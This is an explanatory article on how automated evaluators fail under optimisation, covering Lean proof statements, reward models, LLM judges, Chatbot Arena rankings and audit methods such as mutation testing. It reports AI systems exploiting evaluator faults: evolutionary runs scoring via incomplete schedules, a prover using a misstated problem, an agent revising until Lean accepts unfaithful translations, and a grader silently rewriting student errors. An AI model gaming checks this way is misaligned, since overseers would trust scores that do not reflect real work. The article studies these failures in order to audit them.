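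The fault also distorts the comparison based on single runs. AdaEvolve has the highest average, 4,766, ahead of EvoX at 4,255. If the two AdaEvolve runs that exploited the fault each scored about 21,277, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, which would put AdaEvolve last. The study also concludes that AdaEvolve gains nothing on this task after 40 rounds, but that may be because the exploit had appeared by then. A check that every transaction was in the schedule would have rejected both incomplete programs. Oved and colleagues kept the official evaluator so that their scores would be comparable with earlier work.

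## Proof checkers: a valid proof of the wrong statement

The scheduling evaluator accepted incomplete schedules because nobody had written a check for missing transactions. A proof checker can replace a limited set of tests with a proof that covers every input. But someone still has to write the statement to be proved, and they can leave out the same kind of requirement.

### What Lean guarantees

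Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements, programs and proofs about both. Its kernel, a small core program, checks every step of a proof. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 statements in Lean, including 1,642 open research problems. A solution counts as correct if and only if the kernel accepts it and it uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. The paper calls this an "indisputable ground truth", and people often describe proof checkers similarly, as evaluators without false positives.

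When a proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement has almost certainly been proved. The known exceptions are technical, such as a bug in the kernel or a submission that redefines a symbol in the statement, and additional tools check for such redefinitions. But Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches the question someone meant to ask. In the online discussion *Erdos problem #728 was solved more or less autonomously by AI*, an employee of Harmonic, which makes a theorem-proving system called Aristotle, wrote that a Lean proof leaves no doubt, assuming that people have formalized the statement correctly.

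### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose a developer wants a program f that sorts lists of whole numbers, with a proof that it works. The specification is:

for every list L, each number in f(L) is no larger than the next.

A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. An empty list has no neighbouring numbers to be in the wrong order, so the proof is trivial and Lean would accept it.

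One way to find such a gap is to try the specification on outputs that are known to be wrong. For L = [3, 1, 3], the developer might consider four conditions:

| Output | In order | Same length as L | Same values, ignoring repeats | Same count of each value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [ ] | yes | no | no | no |
| [0, 0, 0] | yes | yes | no | no |
| [1, 3] | yes | no | yes | no |
| [1, 1, 3] | yes | yes | yes | no |
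| [3, 1, 3] | no | yes | yes | yes |
| [1, 3, 3] (correct) | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The first three conditions together still accept [1, 1, 3]. The first and last reject every wrong output, so the repaired specification is:

for every list L, f(L) is in order, and every number occurs exactly as often in f(L) as in L.

Wrong examples reveal only the gaps somebody thought to look for. For whole numbers, the developer can also prove that the repaired specification allows exactly one output for each list. The specification still accepts a program that tries every possible order until it finds the right one, which would be far too slow to use on a list of 50 numbers. If the list held customers sorted by surname, the specification also wouldn't determine which of two customers named Smith comes first.

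### Erdős problem 124

Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects the many problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. One Friday night in November 2025, Boris Alexeev started Aristotle on several of the open ones. He recounts in *Formalization of Erdős problems* that he woke to an email saying Aristotle had solved problem 124, which Erdős had listed as open in two collections published in 1997.

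The problem starts with a set of different bases d, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. In each base, some numbers have only the digits 0 and 1, which makes them sums of distinct powers of the base. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of such numbers, one from each base.

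It can, and the proof is short. List the powers of all the bases in increasing order, which for 3, 4 and 7 gives 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. By Brown's criterion, every positive whole number is a sum of different entries in the list if no entry exceeds the total of the earlier ones by more than 1. Let M be any entry. The earlier powers of each base d add up to at least (M − 1)/(d − 1), so the earlier powers of all the bases add up to at least M − 1, as the criterion requires.

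In 1996, Erdős and three co-authors asked a harder question. Google DeepMind lists both versions in Lean. In the harder one, the numbers taken from each base d must also be divisible by dᵏ, for some fixed k ≥ 1. This removes the 1s from the list, so the argument fails at the first entry, which is at least 3 and has nothing before it. A week after Aristotle's proof, Alexeev wrote that this version appeared to still be open.

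Harmonic's co-founder Vlad Tenev wrote that "mathematical superintelligence is getting closer by the minute," according to Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a thread on a forum for Lean users, Nguyễn (2025) asked whether Aristotle's solution to Erdős problem 124 was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody who knew the problem should first confirm that the statement was right. Bloom then explained that the proof was correct and answered a question Erdős had asked, but that this was the easier of two questions and about as hard as a competition problem. He speculated that Erdős might have miswritten the question in 1997.

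The Lean statement also contained an unintended extra assumption, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it. The important difference was between two written versions of the question, so even a perfect translation of the 1997 version into Lean would not have removed it.

Other errors arose in translation. The Lean version of problem 480 mistakenly required m, rather than n, to be nonzero, and Aristotle used this error to find a counterexample. Alexeev found such misstatements more common than he had expected.

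The source again left a condition out of problem 728, but people added it. The problem asks for whole numbers a, b and n such that a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, where a and b are each larger than a small fraction of n, and a + b − n is larger than a multiple of log n. As written, a = b = n works for any large n, because the two products are identical. The corrected version also limits a + b − n to a slightly larger multiple of log n, which rules this answer out. In January 2026, Tao, a mathematician who follows this work closely, reported that AI had solved the problem more or less autonomously, in keeping with the intent that the website's community had reconstructed.

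### How often formal statements are wrong

*Formal Conjectures* reports 291 corrected misstatements. In 252 of them (87%), the informal statement was clear and the person or system translating it into Lean made the mistake. Another 23 came from conventions the source didn't state, and 16 from errors in the source. The count includes only errors that somebody noticed, so it doesn't give an error rate.

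*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often translations that Lean accepts misstate the original. An agent based on GPT-5.2, with access to search tools and Lean's error messages, translated 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. Lean accepted 198 of the translations as well formed, and two LLM judges accepted 131 of those as faithful. Three people reviewed the other 67 without seeing the judges' verdicts, and a majority found 54 of them wrong. An expert checked 70 of the 131 that the judges had accepted and rejected 3. These figures suggest that about 30% of the well-formed translations did not say what the textbook said.

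Lean's error messages helped the agent produce more good translations and more bad ones. Without tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 well-formed translations, of which the judges rejected 9. With the error messages alone, it produced 203, of which they rejected 76. The agent kept revising until Lean accepted the result, much like resampling until an output passes a test that ignores meaning. Among runs with error messages, the judges accepted 82.9% of the translations that took one or two steps but 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24. As with resampling, the longer runs may have had harder tasks.

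Revision can also hide a mistake the system is supposed to catch. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks students' proofs by translating each step into Lean. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). In 12 cases, a student had made a small error, such as multiplying matrices whose sizes don't match. Lean could not accept the step as written, so the system corrected the error, despite an instruction to preserve the student's meaning.

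Human translations aren't necessarily better than machine translations. *ReForm* (2025) reports errors of meaning in 16.4% of the human-written statements in miniF2F, a set of school-level problems, and 38.5% of those in ProofNet, which covers undergraduate mathematics. Human reviewers found errors in 13.9% of the paper's machine translations for miniF2F and 30.6% of those for ProofNet.

Newer models seem to do much better on textbook statements. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 one attempt at each statement, without tools, and over 94% of each model's translations were well formed. GPT-5.2, the only judge, rejected 54 of them in total, but two newer models reviewed those rejections and attributed only 4 to translation errors and most of the rest to mistakes by the judge. The true number of translation errors could be higher, because nobody reviewed the translations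 that GPT-5.2 had accepted and one of the two reviewers was Opus 5.5 itself. Both tested models may also have seen the textbooks in training.

All of these rates come from mathematics, and the rate for program specifications could be quite different.

### Checking the statement

Mathematicians can test a definition by proving simple facts that should follow from it, much as programmers can test a specification by trying it on wrong programs. More than a third of the statements in *Formal Conjectures* are test lemmas or other basic facts of this kind. One definition in the collection was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, but it also required the coefficients beyond the highest power to be odd, and those are always zero and therefore even. No polynomial could satisfy it, so any claim about "every polynomial with odd coefficients" would have been trivially true. Trying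 to prove that x + 1 met the definition would have revealed the error.

Another check is to try to prove that the statement is false. Google DeepMind regularly runs AlphaProof, its theorem-proving system, on the collection to try to prove and to disprove the statements. A statement that is false by accident often has a very simple counterexample. Mathematicians found a counterexample to the original problem 56 in 1994, with a parameter of 212. The formal statement lacked an assumption, so Aristotle was able to refute it with numbers as small as 2.

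Lean's conventions can cause such accidents too. According to one textbook statement, a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The assumption that the matrices have inverses is implicit, but Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition without containing the identity, so the formal statement is false.

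Trying to disprove a statement can't reveal that it is true but too weak, as with the sorting specification or the easier version of problem 124. In those cases, the warning sign is a surprisingly easy proof, and someone has to read the statement to find out why the proof was easy.

*Formal Conjectures* requires people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics to review every contribution. Reading a statement and its definitions usually takes far less work than reading the proof, but experts still disagree. Three reviewers gave the matrix statement scores of 10, 5 and 2. In two other cases, a majority of the reviewers in *Beyond Compilation* approved translations containing errors that Lean later confirmed. One translation omitted the assumption that a ≤ b, without which the statement is false.

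It also helps to settle the formal statement before anyone has a proof, so that nobody can adjust it to fit the proof. When OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations in 2026, its Lean proof used the statement already in Google DeepMind's collection, with only technical changes.

### Why searches find the misstated problems

Joseph Myers pointed out in Nguyễn's thread that the literal version of an open problem can be much easier to prove or disprove than the intended one. A system that attempts hundreds of open problems will therefore tend to solve the misstated ones first.

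Not every misstatement makes a problem easier. An audit of 100 statements in *Formal Conjectures*, drawn at random from those that weren't open problems, found at least 14 unfaithful ones. Seven were valid problems at least as hard as intended, four were impossible to prove, and only three were too weak.

Even a 3% rate of faulty statements can matter a great deal when real solutions are rare. If a system attempts 1,000 open problems, 30 of which have statements that are too weak, and it proves half of those 30, it will produce 15 valid proofs that don't solve the intended problems.

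| Sound problems the system can solve | Proofs of sound statements | Proofs of weak statements | Share of proofs that settle the wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 15 | 61% |
| 5% | 49 | 15 | 24% |
| 20% | 194 | 15 | 7% |

Lean would accept all of these proofs. A smaller share of a stronger system's successes would be misleading, as long as weak statements were no more common among the problems it attempted.

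The available evidence fits the first row best. *Formal Conjectures* says that when people inspect AlphaProof's proofs and disproofs across the collection, they mostly find misstatements. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that AlphaProof Nexus, a later Google DeepMind system, solved 9 of the 353 open Erdős problems it attempted, or 2.5%. If 3% of those 353 statements had been too weak, about 11 would have been flawed, more than the number of problems solved. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* reports that the system was also good at catching flawed formalizations.

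Google DeepMind's collection therefore requires a person to check the statement whenever a system settles an open problem. Choosing the problems carefully beforehand should also help. For Adamczewski and Bloom's 2026 benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős*, Bloom selected 68 of 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or two problems, so if one of those were misstated, it would account for half of the score.

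## Reward models, LLM judges and human votes

A proof checker needs an exact statement, and nobody can write one for "a helpful answer" or "readable code". Developers instead ask people which outputs they prefer and turn the choices into a score. They may train a reward model to predict these choices, prompt a language model to judge the outputs, or rank whole models by public vote. These evaluators can score candidates that no test suite covers, but their errors are harder to find because there is often no correct answer to compare their scores with.

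### From choices to a score

People find it hard to say whether an answer deserves 7 or 8 out of 10, so developers usually show them two answers and ask which is better. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns these choices into scores. It gives each output a number r and assumes that people prefer A to B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If outputs A and B have equal scores, the model predicts an even split. If A leads by 1, it predicts that 73% of people will prefer A, and if A leads by 2, 88%. If 80 people in 100 prefer A to B, the best-fitting lead is log(80/20), or about 1.39. If 80 in 100 also prefer B to C, A leads C by 2.77, and the model predicts that 94% would prefer A to C, even if nobody has compared them. To train a reward model, developers adjust a neural network until its scores make the recorded choices as likely as possible. The network can then score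 outputs that nobody has seen.

A single score hides disagreement among raters. Suppose 60 raters in 100 always prefer short answers and 40 always prefer detailed ones. The fitted lead for short answers is 0.41, the same as if all 100 raters mildly preferred short answers. Best-of-N would pick the shorter of two otherwise equal answers for everybody. With a different group of raters, it might always pick the detailed one, so whoever recruits the raters helps to decide what the evaluator rewards.

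The choice of prompts also affects the scores. Much of the research in this area uses Chatbot Arena, a public website where a visitor writes a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor votes for one answer, for a tie or for "both are bad", and learns the models' names only afterwards. Because visitors choose the prompts and the platform chooses which models answer, a score based on these votes reflects what a self-selected group of people wanted from the models they were shown.

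### A large model in place of people

Measuring how far a developer can optimise a reward model before true quality suffers takes far more human judgements than researchers can usually afford. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth. They trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the 100,000 pairs of answers that the gold model had labelled. A language model then wrote N answers to each prompt, the proxy picked one, and the gold model scored the pick.

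As N increased, the average gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy's own score kept rising. The gain over a random answer closely followed

R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence given earlier for best-of-N. The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors cancel the improvement. The slope of R is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. At twice that distance, d = α/β, the whole gain has gone.

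With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2. This is a divergence of 4, which corresponds to about 147 candidates.

| N | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0.00 |

Ten candidates give most of the benefit, and going well past the peak reduces the gain only slightly, because d grows slowly with N. The loss was much larger in the earlier loophole example, where half the value disappeared between 100 and 1,000 candidates. A better reward model would help more than a better choice of N. Halving β to 0.125 would raise the gain at 1,000 candidates from 0.95 to 1.69. It would also double the maximum gain, but a developer would need 24 million candidates to reach it.

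Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. In their experiments, β fell steadily as the proxy got larger. They attribute β mainly to extremal Goodhart, because selection favours answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. Normally distributed random errors, like those in the earlier example, would not have made quality fall.

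A larger language model started with better answers and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Reinforcement learning followed a different curve, R = d(α − β log d). It reached a higher peak than best-of-N but needed much more divergence for the same improvement, so the same divergence can mean very different amounts of optimisation under the two methods.

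### What more comparisons can buy

Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't help, but training on 8,000 different ones did. The team could not find a simple rule for how the gain grows with the amount of data.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the allowed divergence, they find that the gain is roughly proportional to

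√(min{log M, K}).

The proof treats the true values of answers as independent draws from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about any others, so the best anyone can do with them is pick the best of those 2M. The gain therefore grows no faster than √(log M), by the earlier formula for the largest of n normal draws. The divergence imposes a similar limit, since it is roughly log N for the best of N. The lower of the two limits determines the gain. Once K exceeds log M, more searching can't help, and in practice it may do harm.

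If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by only 40%. Doubling the gain at 600 comparisons would take 600⁴ comparisons, or about 130 billion.

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using up to 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. About a third of these prompts concerned coding, 8% mathematics and 7% creative writing, while over half had no recorded topic. The researchers then tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, and recorded the highest average gold score it reached at any N.

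For the smallest proxies, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 57.1% for M itself. But plain log M explained 99.0%, and ten proxies in each fit are too few to distinguish the two formulas. The advantage of √(log M) was clearer for the larger proxies. When the researchers added random noise that reversed a third of the labels, the variation explained fell to about 95–96%, and log M did slightly better for the smallest proxies. The experiments therefore show strongly diminishing returns from more data but are weaker evidence for the exact formula.

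Developers also can't use the formula to choose N, because the full version replaces M with pM, where p is the share of answers in the data that are relevant to a given prompt. In practice, p is unknown.

### When the gold model is wrong

One question in the OpenAI experiment was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" As N increased, a small proxy picked these answers:

| N | Subject of the chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
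|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The experiment can detect errors like the tornado, which the proxy scored highly and the gold model did not, but it misses errors like the pothole. Anyone who knows the riddle would prefer the sponge, but the gold model scored the pothole higher, so the experiment counts the change from sponge to pothole as an improvement.

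A synthetic gold standard measures only how far the proxy departs from the gold model. Gao and colleagues identify a second source of overoptimisation that their experiment doesn't capture, the gap between the labels and what people intend. Their example is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. If the proxy and the gold model make the same mistakes, true quality may peak at a smaller N than the gold score does.

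The noise in Aouad and colleagues' labels has a similar limitation, because it was independent from one pair to the next. More comparisons could average out that noise, but not a mistake that most raters share, such as being impressed by confident wrong answers. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

### A judge that agrees overall and selects badly

Instead of training a reward model, many developers prompt an existing language model to grade each answer. Before relying on this judge, they often check how well its grades correlate with trusted ones. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows why this check can mislead.

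A judge's scores can correlate strongly with the true values of the answers even when the judge picks the worse answer to every prompt. For example, two answers to an easy prompt might be worth 0.9 and 0.8, and the judge might give them 85 and 90. Two answers to a hard prompt might be worth 0.3 and 0.2, and the judge might give them 20 and 25. The judge picks the worse answer both times, yet the correlation across all four answers is 0.97. It is high because the judge gives higher scores to answers to the easy prompt, which doesn't help anyone choose between two answers to the same prompt.

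Landesberg had GPT-5 grade four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100, and compared its grades with stored reference scores. The correlation was 0.47 overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in the judge's grades and 81% of the variation in the reference scores. One can calculate from these figures that a judge with no ability to compare answers to the same prompt would still have had an overall correlation of about 0.41.

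To measure selection directly, Landesberg uses recovery, the share of the possible improvement over a random choice that the judge achieves:

recovery = (judge's pick − random pick) / (best answer − random pick),

with each term averaged over prompts. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%. It picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, when chance would give about 25%.

Ties were a large part of the problem. The judge used only about 20 different grades, and in 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt, both answers got the same grade. If four answers are worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the judge gives them all 85, the choice is random and the chosen answer is worth 0.74 on average. Rescaling the grades can't separate tied answers. In a test with five judges, rescaling raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged.

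Asking the judge to compare two answers directly reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% on 7,000 pairs and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. Both recovery figures are inflated because 500 of the pairs include a deliberately bad answer. Where the grades had tied but the reference scores differed, the direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time, so the judge could evidently detect differences that its grades did not show.

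The improvement also didn't carry over to a stricter test, in which the judge compared every pair among four candidate answers. GPT-4.1-mini's recovery fell from 26.2% with grades to 12.3% with comparisons, which used 2.4 times as many tokens. GPT-5's fell from 79.8% to 68.6%. These tests covered only 100 and 40 prompts, and GPT-5's high recovery with grades shows how much the result depends on the sample. Developers would have to test direct comparison on their own task before relying on it.

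Landesberg compared five judges on another 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The overall correlation ranks these five judges in the same order as recovery does, so it is somewhat useful for choosing a judge. But it is a poor guide to how much the chosen judge will achieve, partly because it depends on which answers the test includes. Adding the deliberately bad answers to the main test raised GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling similar answers apart.

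In the main test, the four answers came from different models or instructions. Developers who use best-of-N usually draw all the candidates from one model, which may make them harder to tell apart. Landesberg tested this setup in a 24-prompt pilot with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and found an overall correlation of 0.70 and a recovery of 2.2%. With so few prompts, the recovery figure could easily be far off.

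### Tastes that readers don't share

A judge can also reward irrelevant differences. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers in plain prose with answers in markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold type. Four of the five LLM judges chose markdown almost every time. This might have been reasonable if markdown was easier to read, so the researchers showed 30 of the pairs to people. Their preference for markdown was much weaker, with one annotator choosing it 63% of the time. The fifth judge, GPT-4o, was close to the human readers. Thirty pairs are too few to measure each judge's bias precisely, but such a large gap between the other four judges and the human readers is unlikely to be due to chance.

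Selection can turn a preference like this into a nearly uniform style. Suppose half of all candidates use markdown, quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 whether or not they use it, and the judge adds 1 to the score of every markdown answer. A markdown answer then wins 63% of the time with two candidates and about 94% of the time with 100. With 100 candidates, the bonus lowers the winner's average quality only from 2.5 to 2.3, so a developer who tracked only quality might not notice that plain prose had almost disappeared.

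The evidence is mixed on whether LLM judges still favour longer answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, and found that verbosity had almost no effect on any of them. It concludes that this bias has shrunk substantially over two generations of models. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) still found a verbosity bias in all five 2026 LLM judges it tested, although their tendency to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt had almost disappeared. The two studies used different tests and measures, so both could be right, and a newer judge may still have a bias that one benchmark no longer detects.

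### Publishing the best of many models

Chatbot Arena ranks models by Bradley–Terry scores fitted to human votes, so it avoids the quirks of LLM judges. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that some companies could use these votes for a best-of-N search over whole models, by privately testing several unreleased variants, releasing the one with the highest score and leaving the other scores unpublished.

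In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta before the release of its Llama 4 models, or 43 including those on the Arena's leaderboard for vision models. Google had 10. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. The NeurIPS conference later accepted the paper, and the abstract published there attributes the 27 variants to "one provider" rather than to Meta.

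A test of how much luck could contribute to scores used two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly points out that the two copies' margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. This doesn't answer the objection, because publishing the higher of two scores exaggerates a model's quality when they differ only by noise. The margins were about 21 points either way. If those are the usual 95% margins, the highest of 27 equally good variants would score about 20 points too high on average.

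The size of the effect in practice is less clear. The paper's summary says that testing 10 variants raised the best score by about 100 points in a simulation, while the main text says that 20 variants raised it by about 50. With normally distributed scores, the first figure requires a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27, so they can't describe the same simulation. LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily, and puts the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest of 50 such scores would be about 14 points too high. The inflation also fades as new visitors vote on the released model.

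LMArena says that any company may test as many variants as the site has room for, that it published its testing policy in March 2024, and that helping developers find their best model is a good thing. It had also replied that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found this reply disappointing because it doesn't address companies choosing the variant with the highest score. He added that the public would have learned from the unpublished scores how well companies were doing at building useful models. LMArena planned to mark a released model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes if the company had tested more than 10 variants at once.

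New votes can correct a score that was high by luck, but not one that is high because the variant pleases Arena visitors in ways that matter little elsewhere. Companies with more models on the site also collect more of its prompts and votes, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. To test how much such data helps, they trained a model on mixtures containing different shares of it. As the share rose from 0 to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks.

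LMArena replies that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an LLM judge, so the result isn't evidence about human votes. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard's rankings and those based on human votes. But that figure comes from comparing many models of very different strength, and Landesberg's results show that such a correlation can be high even when an evaluator is poor at close comparisons. The correlation therefore doesn't establish that visitors would have preferred the retrained model twice as often.

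## How evaluation functions are audited and repaired

A high correlation with human votes is only partial evidence that an evaluator works, and most other checks are also incomplete. Reviewing the requirements can show that no test covers security, but it can't reveal a bug in the timing code. Running programs known to be bad can expose that bug, but not a loophole nobody has thought of. An audit therefore needs several methods, some of which can start before any search begins.

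### Does the score measure what people meant?

An audit can begin with a list of the requirements a candidate must meet. Beside each one, the developers note whether an automatic check covers it, a person will check it, or nobody will. For the two patches in the first section, an entry such as "no security flaws: unchecked" would have exposed the omission before the search began.

*Measuring what Matters* includes a checklist for this step, which advises developers to define what they are measuring, name the aspects they leave out and measure each component separately. Of the 445 articles in the review, 78% defined what their benchmark measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured the right thing, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The articles date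 from 2024 or earlier, so practice may have improved since. The review did not test the checklist, so it can't show how many errors the checklist would prevent.

Developers rarely think of every requirement, partly because many errors affect other people instead. They can show users and maintainers pairs of candidates and ask which they would accept and why. METR's maintainers, for example, rejected patches that passed the tests but were of poor quality, which the tests did not measure. Some of the people affected will never see the program, such as patients whom a model ranked by their care costs. In such cases, reviewers can examine who gets selected, for example through a breakdown of the chosen patients by race. But reviewers can disagree, and they may miss a fault such as a security flaw unless they know how to look for it.

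Statistics can also test whether a score measures what it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out two standard conditions. A score should correlate with other measures of the same thing (convergent validity) and less strongly with measures of different things (discriminant validity). If a mathematics benchmark correlates no better with another mathematics benchmark than with a history quiz, it is hard to argue that it measures mathematical ability in particular. If a readability score has a correlation of 0.5 with maintainers' ratings and 0.8 with program length, it probably measures length more than readability. When a score is used for selection, the correlation has to be calculated among candidates for the same task, for the reason Landesberg's tests of LLM judges showed. Even then, a correlation found among ordinary candidates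 may not hold for the extreme ones that a search selects.

### Does the code apply the criterion correctly?

The simplest test of an evaluator is to run it on candidates whose quality is known. It should accept the good ones, including solutions that differ greatly from the developers' own, and reject the bad ones. Published evaluators sometimes fail this test badly. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) tests the evaluators of two agent benchmarks this way. It also cites earlier audits of two other benchmarks, in which the evaluators of MathConstruct, a mathematics benchmark, accepted all 127 of the invalid constructions that applied to them, and KernelBench's official evaluator missed 16.9% of demonstrated faults.

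Mutation testing produces bad candidates automatically. A tool or a language model makes small changes to a correct program, and each changed version is called a mutant. If a mutant passes every test, the tests may have a gap. The mutation score is the share of mutants that fail at least one test.

Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders of at least $50, with all prices in whole dollars. The two original tests check that a $20 order doesn't qualify and that an $80 order does.

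| Condition in the program | $20 | $80 | $50 | $49 | First test to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| total ≥ 50 (correct) | no | yes | yes | no | none |
| total ≤ 50 | yes | no | yes | yes | $20 |
| total > 50 | no | yes | no | no | $50 |
| total ≥ 40 | no | yes | yes | yes | $49 |
| total > 49 | no | yes | yes | no | none |

The original tests detect only one of the four mutants, a mutation score of 25%. Adding tests for orders of $50 and $49 raises the score to 75%. No test can detect the last mutant, because with whole-dollar prices it does exactly what the correct program does.

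No general procedure can identify every equivalent mutant, so a score below 100% doesn't always mean that a test is missing. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 5–20% of mutants are equivalent, while *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) treats the share as negligible in practice.

Most mutants are also easy to detect and therefore reveal little. Kiele and colleagues showed the existing tests to a language model and asked for a subtle bug that would pass them. They used the HumanEval and MBPP problems, where the extended EvalPlus tests could confirm that a surviving mutant was wrong. On HumanEval, 87.7% of the mutants passed the original tests and failed an extended one, compared with 12.2% when the model couldn't see the tests and 4.4% for a conventional rule-based tool. The figures for MBPP were 79.1%, 23.0% and 5.7%. Showing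 the model the tests makes it much better at finding gaps, but someone still has to write the missing tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) does both for SWE-bench. It generates plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then adds tests to reject them, while trying not to tie the new tests to details of the original fix.

Because mutation testing starts from a program that people believe is correct, it can't reveal a requirement that this program ignores. For example, if a shop doesn't offer free delivery overseas but its program never looks at the address, every mutant will probably ignore the address too.

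### Does the score hold up under search?

An evaluator can pass all of these checks and still fail once a search selects the highest-scoring candidates. Inspecting ordinary candidates is a poor way to detect this failure. In the earlier example, one candidate in 1,000 exploits a loophole, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 does so 63% of the time. A reviewer who reads 100 random candidates has a 10% chance of seeing the exploit, while one who reads the winners of five separate searches of 1,000 has a more than 99% chance. An audit should therefore sample winners, produced with the same model and number of candidates per search that the developers intend to use.

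If the reviewer finds no faults, the fault rate could still be above zero. When a share p of winners is faulty, the chance that n random winners are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because ln 20 is about 3. A reviewer who finds no faults in n random winners can therefore be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With no faults among 60 winners, the limit is 5%, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300 winners without a fault. One fault among 60 raises the limit to nearly 8%.

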